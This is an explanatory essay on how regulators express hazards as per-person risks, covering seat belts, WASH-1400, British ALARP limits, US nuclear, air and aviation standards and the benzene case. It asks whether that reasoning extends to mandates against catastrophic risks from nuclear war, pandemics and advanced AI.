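# Per-person risk comparisons and the case for mandates against catastrophic technology risks

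## The argument from small personal risks to legal duties

Governments require people and companies to take precautions against hazards that are very unlikely to kill any particular person. Many countries, for example, fine drivers who don't wear a seat belt, although a driver who leaves it off for one journey will almost certainly arrive unhurt and may well go years without one unharmed. Such a rule is a *mandate*, a legal duty to take a precaution whether or not those who pay for it or benefit from it would choose it.

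Officials often defend a mandate by estimating the risk per person, comparing it with familiar risks or fixed limits, and weighing it against the cost of the precaution. Physicists, philosophers and AI researchers have since applied the same reasoning to technologies that might kill most or all people at once, including nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens, particle colliders and advanced AI. It isn't obvious that reasoning developed for risks like car crashes also applies to these technologies.

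Written out as premises, the case for the seat belt runs like this:

1. The hazard gives each person a probability *p* of dying over a stated period.
2. Regulators in other fields already require precautions against risks of that size.
3. The precaution lowers *p* at an acceptable cost.
4. So the law should require the precaution.

The *individual risk*, or per-person risk, *p* is the probability that a given person dies from a hazard over a stated period or activity. It means little unless the people are specified as well as the period. *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), by Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses hang-gliding as an example. A national average risk of one in twenty million is meaningless because hardly anyone hang-glides, and the useful figure is the risk to the people who do.

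The premise about other fields is an appeal to consistency. Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, reasoned this way about reactors. According to *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025), he recommended an upper bound of about one death a year per 10,000 people, arguing that people normally accept risks of that size in everyday life.

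If two fields treat equal risks unequally, the lax one may be too lax, or the strict one may be wasting money. Lewis (2023), in "Most*, small probabilities aren't pascalian", defends precautions against remote risks but grants that slightly laxer airline safety might save enough to be worth a disaster or two a year. HSE also cautioned that the same one-in-1,000 chance of death from two hazards need not mean the same thing to everyone, since people may dread one hazard more or have less choice about it. The comparison therefore does not prove the case for a precaution, though anyone who rejects the precaution still has to explain what makes this risk different.

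"Acceptable cost" also needs a test. British safety law obliges an operator to pay for a precaution unless the expense is grossly disproportionate to the risk, while American agencies assign a monetary value, known as the value of a statistical life, to the lives they expect to save. Even a precaution that is well worth its cost doesn't always call for a law. Seat belt laws mostly protect the people they bind, and HSE explains such rules simply by saying that society regulates voluntary risks when they affect enough people. Rules on industrial hazards have a more natural justification, which HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* takes from the Health and Safety at Work Act. People who create risks through their work are responsible for protecting workers and the public from them. Competition is another reason for a law. Fortune (2026) reported that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist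 at the University of California, Berkeley, believes the chief executives of the main AI companies all want to disarm but that none can do it alone, because rivals would overtake the company and investors would remove its head. If he is right, companies will not take the precaution voluntarily, and only a rule that binds all of them could bring it about.

### The extended argument

The extended version keeps the form and changes the hazard:

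1. A technology gives each person now alive a probability *p* of dying in a catastrophe that it causes.
2. Regulators in other fields already require precautions against individual risks of that size, or far smaller ones.
3. Some precaution would lower *p* at an acceptable cost.
4. So the law should require that precaution.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley estimate that the average US citizen has about a 1% chance per decade of dying in a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics, and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. They treat the three as independent, so the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, and the chance of at least one is 17%. At a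 constant rate, that is about 1.85% per decade. They expect the world's population to stay below 9 billion until 2035, so each person's chance of dying is at least five-ninths of 1.85%, or 1.03%. A small correction for Americans who will die of something else first brings this to about 1%.

Shulman and Thornley describe this as about ten times the risk of dying in a car accident. The 41,000 road deaths a year that they cite, in a population of 330 million, come to 0.12% per decade, so the ratio is nearer eight, but the inputs matter far more than this rounding. If a reader rejects Ord's AI figure and leaves it out altogether, the same steps give about 0.45% per decade, still three or four times the road risk. The calculation is no use to a reader who distrusts all three figures. To support the third premise, Shulman and Thornley argue that precautions against these catastrophes would pass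 the cost-benefit tests that the US government already uses. Their conclusion is about what governments should spend, so the case for a mandate on private companies needs a further step.

Russell made the argument more bluntly to an audience in New Delhi. He said that European nuclear plants must keep their risk of failure below one in 10 million per year, while some AI companies publicly put the extinction risk from their own technology at 10 to 20% and some of their engineers privately put it at 60 or 70%. Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) reports his conclusion that the industry was off by "a factor of 10 to 50 million". Those percentages are in fact one million to seven million times the reactor limit, and they aren't directly comparable with it because the limit is yearly and the percentages have no stated period. But a 10% risk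 spread evenly over a century would still be about 10,000 times the reactor limit in any one year.

Russell wants the mandate to be a condition of release. In an interview for NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*, he compared it to the rules for aeroplanes and medicines, which manufacturers may not sell until they have met the safety requirements.

Much depends on what counts as a catastrophe. A *global catastrophe* is an event that kills a large share of humanity, but authors differ on how large. Shulman and Thornley set a high bar of 5 billion deaths. They also cite a survey of participants at a 2008 conference, in which the median respondent gave a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic would kill at least 1 billion people before 2100, and a 2% chance that one would cause human extinction. Legislators have set a far lower bar for the similar-sounding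 phrase "catastrophic risk". *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) reports that California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, two state laws on advanced AI, define it as a risk of materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars in damage.

An *existential catastrophe* is human extinction, or another event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential. A war that killed most people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors' descendants recovered, even after several thousand years. Ord puts the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at one in 1,000, a fiftieth of his estimate of the chance of a full-scale nuclear war.

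### Two hazards with the same risk per person

The *expected deaths* from an event are its probability multiplied by the number of people it would kill. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) counts a 0.1% reduction in the probability of extinction as over eight million lives saved in expectation.

The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, challenged a reassurance about a new particle collider at the Brookhaven laboratory in New York. Some people had feared that the collider might produce a form of matter that would consume the Earth. One group of physicists calculated that the chance of this over ten years of running was below 2 in 100 million, and called the bound safe and stringent. Kent multiplied it by the world's population, then about 6 billion, and found that it still allowed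 120 expected deaths. This was an upper limit and not an estimate, so the true figure could have been zero. The same bound sounds very different when stated as a risk to one person, because 2 in 100 million over a decade is a fiftieth of the risk of death by lightning over the same period, which HSE put at one in ten million per year and called negligible.

Two hazards can have the same per-person risk and the same expected deaths even if one kills people separately and the other would kill everyone at once. Suppose one hazard gives each of 8 billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of dying each year, and another has a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone at once. The expected deaths in both cases are 8,000,000,000 × 0.000001 = 8,000 per year.

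| | Each person at risk independently | Everyone at risk together |
|---|---|---|
| Individual risk per year | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected deaths per year | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Deaths in a typical year | about 8,000 | none |
| Deaths over a century | about 800,000 | none, with probability 99.99%; otherwise everyone |

The yearly death toll from the independent hazard hardly varies. Its standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is the square root of 8,000, or about 89, so the toll is between 7,800 and 8,200 in nearly every year. For the shared hazard, the standard deviation is about 8 million, a thousand times the average toll. People could not tell from their own chance of dying which hazard they faced. A statistician could tell within a year by checking whether thousands of deaths had been recorded, since the shared hazard would leave none to count.

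*Societal risk*, the chance that one event kills many people together, distinguishes the two hazards. It is described by how likely each death toll is. HSE gives the example of chemical industry accidents that killed 100 or more people, which happened somewhere in the world about once every four years. The chance of a single event with 100 deaths is zero under the independent hazard above and one in a million per year under the shared hazard. Under the shared hazard, a single event with 8 billion deaths is just as likely.

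### Where the extension may fail

The extended argument takes its precedents from hazards that harm people independently of one another, or from accidents that are limited in reach. These precedents may fail to apply to catastrophic technology risks in four ways.

A catastrophe kills many people at once, and people tend to take a single accident that kills a thousand more seriously than a thousand accidents that kill one person each. HSE attributed this partly to the disruption a large accident causes and the questions it raises about responsibility and public accountability. A per-person figure leaves these effects out. The comparison with car crashes therefore understates the case for precautions if the concentration of deaths makes a catastrophe worse, but it may be about right if the extra alarm is only a quirk of perception. Extinction would also prevent every later generation from existing,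 a loss that no count of present deaths includes. Shulman and Thornley deliberately leave it out because many people deny that it would be an overwhelming moral loss.

**The probability of catastrophe cannot be measured from past cases.** Road deaths can be counted, but no event has ever killed 5 billion people, so Shulman and Thornley rely on published estimates, which draw on near-misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, statistical models and trends in technology. Critics doubt that these methods produce estimates reliable enough to use. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* starts from the point that governments have to set priorities and do not worry much about, for example, alien invasions. An article in Lawfare argues instead that where a technology's path is unclear and the possible harm is catastrophic, regulators should guard against the worst outcome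 without waiting for better probability estimates. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, with advanced AI, where developers mostly use *capability thresholds*. These are levels of AI ability that trigger safeguards, and they do not specify a probability of harm.

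**The probability may be too small to act on.** Philosophers use the term "Pascal's mugging" for the mistake of letting a tiny chance of an astronomically large payoff justify almost any sacrifice. Perhaps anyone who spends heavily to prevent a remote catastrophe is making this mistake. Lewis replies that people routinely act on chances of around one in a million and regard it as ordinary prudence. Airline pilots rehearse engine failures throughout their careers, although he estimates that engine failure causes a fatal crash in fewer than one flight in a million. He does not claim the same for chances like 10⁻⁶⁰. A 1% risk per decade is not remote, but a single precaution might reduce it by only a minute amount. Some of the bounds on collider risk were as low as 2 in 100 billion.

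Drivers choose to drive, but nobody alive has agreed to a chance of extinction from someone else's laboratory, and HSE found that people are far less tolerant of risks that others impose on them. This seems to strengthen the case for a mandate, but it also weakens the comparison with driving, because the danger people accept for their own convenience is poor evidence of what others may do to them. Precautions also impose burdens that people did not choose. Very cautious regulation might deprive people now alive of a cure for some disease. Someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that this decision belongs to democratic institutions, and they object that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have taken it over by invoking speculative existential risks. HSE likewise held that it could describe the risks of nuclear power, but that Parliament and the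 public had to weigh them against the benefits.

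## How a hazard is expressed as a risk per person

The individual risk *p* in the first premise can take very different values for the same hazard. Analysts have to choose a unit, such as a trip, a mile, a year or a lifetime, and decide which people to divide the deaths among. The result is an average, and some of the people it covers may be in far more danger than others.

### From one mile to a lifetime

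Road deaths are a good example of how much the unit matters, because officials count them carefully. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records 39,254 deaths in 2024, or 107 a day. That is 1.19 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles and 11.54 per 100,000 people. The figures below all describe these same deaths, assuming a life expectancy of 79 years.

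| Unit | Average risk of dying on US roads, 2024 |
|---|---|
| One vehicle mile | 1 in 84 million |
| One day | 1 in 3.2 million |
| 500 vehicle miles | 1 in 168,000 |
| One year | 1 in 8,700 |
| A lifetime | 1 in 110 |

The last row is the yearly risk multiplied by 79. The National Safety Council, an American non-profit, uses the same method in *Odds of Dying*, dividing the population by the year's deaths and then by life expectancy. Its figure, given in *Your odds of dying from an accidental opioid overdose*, is 1 in 101. The results differ because the Council counts more deaths than NHTSA. Its total of 42,789 for 2024 includes accidents off the public roads and people who die up to a year after the crash, whereas NHTSA stops at 30 days. Both lifetime figures assume that the 2024 death rate will last for 79 years, and it has already fallen. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic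 Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) gives 36,640 deaths, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. Its *Early Estimate* for the first quarter of 2026 gives 7,770 deaths, 4.3% fewer than a year before.

Philosophers who debate whether tiny probabilities matter tend to quote a lower figure for driving. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, put the risk of death at one in a million per 500 miles. *Some thoughts on fanaticism*, a reply to them, points out that a 500-mile drive consists of 500 one-mile drives, so a person who dismisses the risk of each mile ends up dismissing the risk of the whole journey. The reply recommends using the lifetime risk instead, which it puts at about 1 in 100.

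These two figures are inconsistent. At one in a million per 500 miles, a person would have to travel 5 million miles to reach a 1 in 100 chance of dying. Americans average about 9,700 vehicle miles a year each, or 765,000 in 79 years, so their lifetime risk at that rate would be about 1 in 650. The American risk is actually about six in a million per 500 miles. Part of the gap is because the American rate includes pedestrians and motorcyclists, but the rate for people in passenger cars alone is still about five in a million. Greaves and MacAskill cite a "Department of Transport", so their figure is probably British, and British roads are much safer than American ones.

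A seat belt removes the same share of the risk whatever unit the risk is expressed in. According to NHTSA's *Seat Belt Use in 2025* (2026), it cuts the risk of fatal injury by 45% for people in the front seats of a car, and NHTSA puts the reduction at 60% in light trucks, which include pickups. Suppose the risks in the table were those of riding in a car without a belt. Wearing one would then prevent one death in about 373,000 journeys of 500 miles, or one death among about 240 people over their lifetimes. Both figures describe the same benefit, but the second is a much more persuasive argument for wearing a belt.

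### Which people to count

As with hang-gliding, dividing by the whole population makes a concentrated risk look small. Thomas (2012), in *Regressive Effects of Regulation*, argues that safety rules often force poorer households to pay for reductions in trivial risks. But whether a risk looks trivial depends heavily on the denominator, as one of her own examples shows. Before regulation, workers exposed to arsenic had an 18 in 10,000 chance of dying from it each year, while the risk to the general population was far lower.

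Thomas's main example is a proposed rule requiring rear-view cameras in new cars. Reversing drivers killed about 228 Americans a year, and 44% of the victims were under five. The annual risk was therefore roughly 1 in 1.4 million for the whole population but 1 in 200,000 for young children. Thomas describes the risk as much smaller than that of dying from pregnancy, which she puts at 1 in 300,000. This is true only of the whole-population figure, since the risk to young children is higher than 1 in 300,000. The pregnancy figure also understates the risk to the people exposed, because it divides the deaths by the entire population, including men and children. The United States had about 4 million births a year at the time, so the risk per birth was nearer 1 in 4,500.

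Even the right group can contain people with very different risks. The National Safety Council warns that its odds do not necessarily reflect a given person's chances. It puts the lifetime odds of dying as a motorcyclist at 1 in 726, but that is an average over a population in which most people never ride. NHTSA recorded 6,228 motorcyclist deaths in 2024 against 9.26 million registered motorcycles, or about one death for every 1,500 motorcycles. At that rate, someone who kept one registered for fifty years would have about a 1 in 30 chance of dying on it.

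People who don't wear seat belts are also far from average. In 2024, NHTSA observers found that 8.8% of front-seat occupants were unbelted in daylight, but unbelted people made up 39.7% of the front-seat occupants killed in the daytime. Their death rate was therefore about seven times that of belted occupants. Wearing a belt only roughly halves the risk of dying in a crash, so people who don't wear one presumably also have more crashes, or worse ones.

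In a catastrophe that killed everyone, the average person and the worst-placed person would face the same risk. If a catastrophe killed only some people, analysts have to multiply its probability by the share killed to get the average person's risk, as Shulman and Thornley did with a share of five-ninths.

### An experiment on seat belts

In the 1970s only a small percentage of American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts worked and advertisers had spent years telling them so. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, suspected that people were thinking about one trip at a time. They estimated that one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident, so nearly every trip ends safely, and drivers learn from each one that leaving the belt off does them no harm.

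Their earlier research on insurance suggested that people neglect a rare loss even when it would ruin them. Players in a farm-management game could insure against five hazards, each with an expected loss of $495 and a premium of $500. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a 25% chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 0.2% chance of losing $247,500, which would have made them lose the farm.

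Slovic and colleagues therefore tried a longer unit. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in fifty years of driving. If trips are independent and equally risky, the chance that at least one of them is fatal is

1 − (1 − 1/3,500,000)^40,000 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. The same formula turns a 1 in 100,000 chance of a disabling injury per trip into a 33% chance over the fifty years. Simply adding up the trips would give 40%, which is too high because it counts people who are injured twice.

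They then tested the two units on 38 men and 41 women who had answered an advertisement in the University of Oregon newspaper. Most were students, and the median age was 21. They randomly assigned each person to read the probabilities of death and injury for either a single trip or 40,000 trips. The two groups did not differ beforehand in how often they wore seat belts or how effective they thought belts were.

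Afterwards, 54% of the single-trip group favoured a law requiring belts or air bags, compared with 78% of the lifetime group. Only 4 of the 41 people in the single-trip group expected the information to change their belt use, while 39% of the lifetime group expected to wear belts more.

The experiment can't show that the unit alone made the difference, because each group also read an argument. The single-trip group read that belts were "just not necessary", and the lifetime group read that they were "quite important". Some participants may have agreed with what they read. The sample was also small, with about 40 people in each group, so the 24-point gap in support for a law has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The researchers asked only about intentions. They acknowledged that a favourable attitude might fade after more safe journeys, in which case compulsory belts or air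 bags might be the only way to protect most motorists.

A motorist who thinks a seat belt is very unlikely to help on the next trip is correct, and so is a safety official responsible for millions of motorists who thinks a rise in belt use is certain to save lives. This is a reason for a mandate that doesn't require anyone to have misjudged the odds, but it leaves open whether the official's view should prevail.

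### Reactors, meteorites and car crashes

The Reactor Safety Study (1975), better known as WASH-1400, made the most famous comparison of this kind for a catastrophic hazard. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed it for the US nuclear regulator. His team worked out which combinations of equipment failure and human error could melt a reactor core, estimated how often each would occur, and modelled where the radiation would go and how many people it would kill.

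An executive summary compared the results with more familiar dangers. The average American's yearly chance of dying was about 1 in 4,000 from car crashes, 1 in 2 million from lightning, and 1 in 5 billion from accidents at 100 nuclear reactors. According to the summary, the 100 reactors were also about as likely as falling meteorites to kill 1,000 or more people at once, with a chance of about one in a million per year for each.

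The car figure came from a count of about 56,000 deaths in a year, whereas the reactor figure came from a model of accidents that had never happened. The reactor figure also covered only early deaths and left out the cancers that radiation would cause years later, so the two figures are less comparable than they appear.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later asked a group of outside experts led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Their 1978 report praised the general method and recommended using it more widely. But the reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, and they thought it had greatly understated its margins of error. They criticized the executive summary more harshly, saying it described the study poorly, played down the uncertainties and the full consequences of an accident, and had lent itself to misuse in public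 debate. In January 1979 the Commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the study's estimate of overall accident risk reliable.

The reviewers had not shown that reactors were more dangerous than cars. The two risks in the summary differed by a factor of more than a million, so cars would still have been the larger risk even if the reactor figure was a thousand times too low. The comparison with meteorites was much more sensitive to error. The two probabilities were about equal, so a tenfold error in the reactor estimate would have meant that reactors were ten times as likely as meteorites to kill 1,000 people, or one-tenth as likely.

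### Extinction and car crashes

In April 2016 *The Atlantic* compared a typical person's chance of dying in a car crash with the chance of dying because humanity went extinct, and reported that the second was more than five times as high. The claim came from *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016*, a report by the Global Priorities Project, a research group. In an email to a journalist, the risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman recounted what went wrong. Sandman (2016) explains in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events* that the comparison needs only two numbers: the yearly chance of human extinction, which the report took to be 0.1%, and the yearly chance of dying in a car crash, which the magazine put at 1 in 9,395, or about 0.01%.

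Those figures make extinction about nine times as likely as a fatal crash, so "more than five" looks surprisingly low. The report may have used worldwide road deaths. The World Health Organization put these at about 1.25 million a year at the time, in a population of about 7.3 billion, which is 0.017% and gives a ratio of 5.8. If so, the headline comparison depended on the choice of denominator.

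The 0.1% was a much bigger problem. It came from the Stern Review, a 2006 study of the economics of climate change for the British government. Stern's team discounted the welfare of people in the distant future by 0.1% a year to allow for the possibility that humanity would no longer exist by then. They assumed this number for the model and did not estimate it from evidence about wars, pandemics or asteroids.

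According to Sandman, the assumption turned into an estimate in stages. The report's main text said that the Stern Review had "suggested" a 0.1% chance, which was accurate though misleading. A full-page quotation elsewhere in the report repeated the figure and then called it an "estimate", and The Atlantic based its article on the result. A critic on Tumblr worked out what had happened. The Global Priorities Project acknowledged the mistake in a correction that linked to the critic's post. The Atlantic amended its article, but its note on the change gave the number as .01, which was ten times too high.

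Sandman was forgiving about this. He recalled that journalists had made a similar mistake in 2004, when they reported the output of a hypothetical influenza model as an official forecast of 2 to 7.4 million deaths. He thought the report's main point still held, because people take precautions against car crashes they know are unlikely, and could do the same for unlikely catastrophes. But without the 0.1%, the comparison no longer shows that the two risks are similar in size, which the second premise of the extended argument requires. The only remaining support is the intuition, which Sandman shares, that the chance of catastrophe isn't trivial. Shulman and Thornley's later figure of about 1% per decade is almost the same as 0.1% a year, but they based it on published estimates for particular hazards, so it isn't affected by this mistake.

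Sandman's main criticism was that statistics rarely move people. He thought people mostly judge a risk to be serious because it upsets them, and that they started wearing seat belts to avoid a ticket or to set an example for their children. Recent surveys loosely fit his claim about tickets. In 2025, NHTSA found belt use of 91.9% in states where police may stop a driver just for being unbelted and 88.7% in the others, but those states may differ in other ways. Sandman drew on four decades of consulting and had no controlled test. The 1978 experiment gives some reason to think he underestimated the effect of numbers, at least on what people say they support.

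### Size and acceptability

A comparison with a familiar hazard can help people grasp how large a risk is, because few people intuitively grasp the difference between one in 10,000 and one in 10 million. One in 10,000, for example, is close to a year's risk of dying on American roads. Such a comparison works only if both numbers use the same unit, cover comparable people and rest on evidence of similar quality, or if the risks differ so much that a mismatch would not change the conclusion.

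It's much harder to conclude from this what people should accept, partly because, as HSE said, people mind one large accident more than many small ones. Sandman thinks, for example, that people would probably accept a hazard that kills 50 anonymous people a year across the country, but would certainly reject a one in ten chance of wiping out a neighbourhood of 5,000 people within a decade, although the expected deaths are the same. He adds that their reaction also depends on whether they trust the people in charge.

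In "How Safe Is Safe Enough?" (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested Chauncey Starr's idea that the risks a society already lives with reveal what it finds acceptable. They recruited 76 people through the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, and asked them to rate the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants generally judged the existing risks too high. The sample was small and unrepresentative, but the result undermines the inference that people find a risk acceptable because they live with it.

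In a 1988 manual, Covello, Sandman and Slovic advised chemical-plant managers to compare a plant's risk with the same risk at an earlier date, or with a legal standard. They ranked comparisons with unrelated dangers such as driving or smoking among the worst, since neighbours might feel they were being told what risks to accept. But when Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested 14 of the manual's example comparisons in "What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?" (1990), they found no correlation between participants' ratings and the manual's predictions. So the research doesn't offer a reliable way to make comparisons that people will welcome.

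Driving is an odd benchmark for acceptable risk. Every American state except New Hampshire requires adults to wear seat belts, because legislators did not think the existing death toll was acceptable. If a new hazard is as dangerous as driving, that may therefore be a reason to regulate it, and even a hazard safer than driving might not be safe enough.

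## Legal limits on the risk to one person

Some regulators set a number in advance for how much risk is too much, because comparing a new hazard with driving doesn't settle that question. A *risk limit* is the level of risk above which an activity may not go on without further precautions. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe how companies in other industries use one. A company estimates the risk of what it plans to do. If the estimate is above the limit, the company adds safety measures and estimates again, until the figure falls below the limit.

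Suppose a chemical plant would give its nearest neighbour a 1 in 4,000 chance of dying each year, and the limit is 1 in 10,000. The operator fits an automatic shut-off valve, which lowers the estimate to 1 in 8,000, and then moves the storage tanks away from the houses, which lowers it to 1 in 15,000. The plant may run only after both changes. Managers who are keen to open it can't see the first estimate and decide that 1 in 4,000 is tolerable. Koessler and colleagues count this among the advantages of limits, but they also warn that limits give companies a reason to produce artificially low estimates.

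### The British scheme

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), publish guidelines on how much risk from nuclear power was tolerable. HSE published them in 1988 and revised them in 1992. The guidelines divide risks into three bands. HSE does not allow an *unacceptable* risk and asks for no further precautions against a *broadly acceptable* one. In between, a risk is *tolerable* only if the operator has made it *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP), which means reducing it until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth.

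The word "grossly" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), an English case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, giving extra weight to safety. If 5,000 people live near a plant and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of dying because of it, the expected deaths are 0.05 a year. A barrier that halved the risk for 40 years would therefore prevent one expected death. The operator would build it under an ordinary cost-benefit test if it cost less than the value placed on one life, but under ALARP may have to build it even if it costs several times as much.

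HSE based its upper limit on the risks workers faced. It judged that a risk of death of about 1 in 1,000 per year was the most that any substantial group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and small groups such as divers, helicopter pilots and demolition workers faced a higher risk. HSE made this the limit for workers and divided it by ten for the public, so no large plant may give any member of the public more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying per year. HSE gave no calculation to justify dividing by ten. It wrote that it "seems clear" that the public's limit should be at least ten times lower than the workers', and added that the result happened to match the average risk of dying in traffic. The limit therefore rests on the risks workers already put up with, and Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues had questioned in 1978 whether existing risks show which risks are acceptable.

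The lower line is 1 in a million per year, roughly the risk of being electrocuted at home. HSE thought a risk of this size does not worry people or change how they behave, as long as it brings some benefit and someone is taking proper precautions.

Michael Barnes, who led a later inquiry into a reactor at Hinkley Point, wanted a stricter limit of 1 in 100,000 for the public. HSE adopted his figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, noting that they could broadly achieve it, and kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for large plants in general. Barnes also suggested an average of 1 in 5,000 for workers. HSE declined to make this average a limit because it would depend on whether a company counted its contractors, temporary staff and people who never went near radiation.

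HSE has since extended the scheme from reactors to other industries in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites such as large chemical works, traces its three regions to the nuclear document. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British reactors, makes the tolerability of risk central to its framework.

### American limits and their units

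In its 1986 policy statement on safety goals, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that a reactor accident should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people living near the plant already face, and that the plant's operation should add no more than 0.1% to their risk of dying from cancer. About 5 in 10,000 Americans died in accidents each year in the 1980s and about 2 in 1,000 died of cancer, so the goals came to roughly 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

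Because the limit is a percentage of the accidental death rate, it rises when that rate rises. Accidental deaths per head have increased since 1986, largely because of drug overdoses, so the limit, read literally, now allows reactors to be more dangerous. In practice, analysts have kept using the 1980s figures.

The Commission also called these goals and did not require every plant to prove that it met them. Its staff mostly used substitute targets for how often events occur, such as damage to a reactor core no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) describes a proposed framework for advanced reactors that would make a risk metric a requirement, which the group regards as a departure from earlier practice.

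The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets its limits on cancer risk from air pollutants over a lifetime. In a 1989 rule on benzene emissions, it considered the person most exposed to a plant's emissions, assumed to breathe them at their highest concentration for 70 years. The agency would generally presume the risk acceptable if that person's chance of getting cancer from them was no more than about 1 in 10,000. It then aimed to bring as many people as possible below 1 in a million, considering cost only at this second step. The British limit for the public is also 1 in 10,000, but per year. Spread over 70 years, EPA's figure is about 1 in 700,000 a year, so the highest risk EPA would normally accept is close to the level at which Britain's Health and Safety Executive stops asking for improvements.

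Aviation regulators instead limit how often a failure may occur. In August 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a binding rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024), to standardise how manufacturers assess the systems on large aircraft. Any failure condition that would be catastrophic, normally meaning the loss of the aircraft and multiple deaths, must be "extremely improbable". FAA guidance published three days later, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), defines this as a probability "on the order of" one in a billion or less per flight hour, though a result up to three times higher can still pass.

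The European regulator explains the one-in-a-billion figure in its parallel guidance. Large aircraft used to have about one serious accident per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, or one per 10 million hours. Regulators then made the admittedly arbitrary assumption that an aircraft has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions, and divided that rate equally among them, which allows each one per billion flight hours.

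| Standard | What it limits | Level |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | One person's risk of death from one large plant | 1 in 10,000 per year |
| British "broadly acceptable" line | One person's risk of death from a particular cause | 1 in 1 million per year |
| US nuclear safety goals | Risk of death for people living near a plant | 0.1% of the background risk |
| US air-pollution presumption | Cancer risk of the most exposed person | about 1 in 10,000 per lifetime |
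| US aircraft guidance | Frequency of each catastrophic failure condition | about 1 in 1 billion per flight hour |

The ratio between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a billion doesn't show that aviation is 100,000 times stricter than British industrial safety, because the British limit covers a person's risk over a year and the aircraft limit covers one failure condition for each hour of flight. Converting the aircraft limit to a person's yearly risk requires knowing how many such failure conditions the aircraft has and how many hours the person flies. If there were 100, each exactly at the limit, someone who flew 20 hours a year would have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying from one of them, and a pilot who flew 800 hours would have a 1 in 12,500 chance, which is close to the British limit for the public. The aircraft limit also doesn't account for how many people are on board. Some regulators do limit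 multiple deaths. The American rules for rocket launches, for example, cap expected casualties.

### The benzene decision

American agencies cannot always regulate a risk merely because it exists. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Benzene causes leukaemia at high exposures, but OSHA had no direct evidence of cases at 10 parts per million. Its policy was to presume that no level of a cancer-causing substance is safe unless industry proved otherwise, and to set the lowest feasible limit.

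The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the standard in 1980, in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute*, by five votes to four. Justice Stevens, in an opinion that three colleagues largely joined, reasoned that Congress had told OSHA to make workplaces safe, and that "safe" does not mean "risk-free". Before setting a standard, the agency had to find that workers faced a significant risk that the standard would reduce. Justice Rehnquist cast the fifth vote because he thought Congress had unconstitutionally left the basic choice to the agency.

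Stevens illustrated "significant" with two examples, in a part of the opinion that only two other justices joined. A "one in a billion" chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant. If the odds are "one in a thousand" that regularly inhaling petrol vapour containing 2% benzene will be fatal, "a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant". He left OSHA to choose a figure between the two and said that the requirement was not "a mathematical straitjacket".

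Stevens's two examples are closer together than they look, because one is the risk of a single drink of water and the other is the risk of a habit. A person who takes eight drinks a day for 70 years takes about 204,000, and at one in a billion each, the lifetime risk is about 1 in 5,000. Taken literally, his example of a trivial risk adds up to a fifth of his example of a significant one, though he probably did not intend this.

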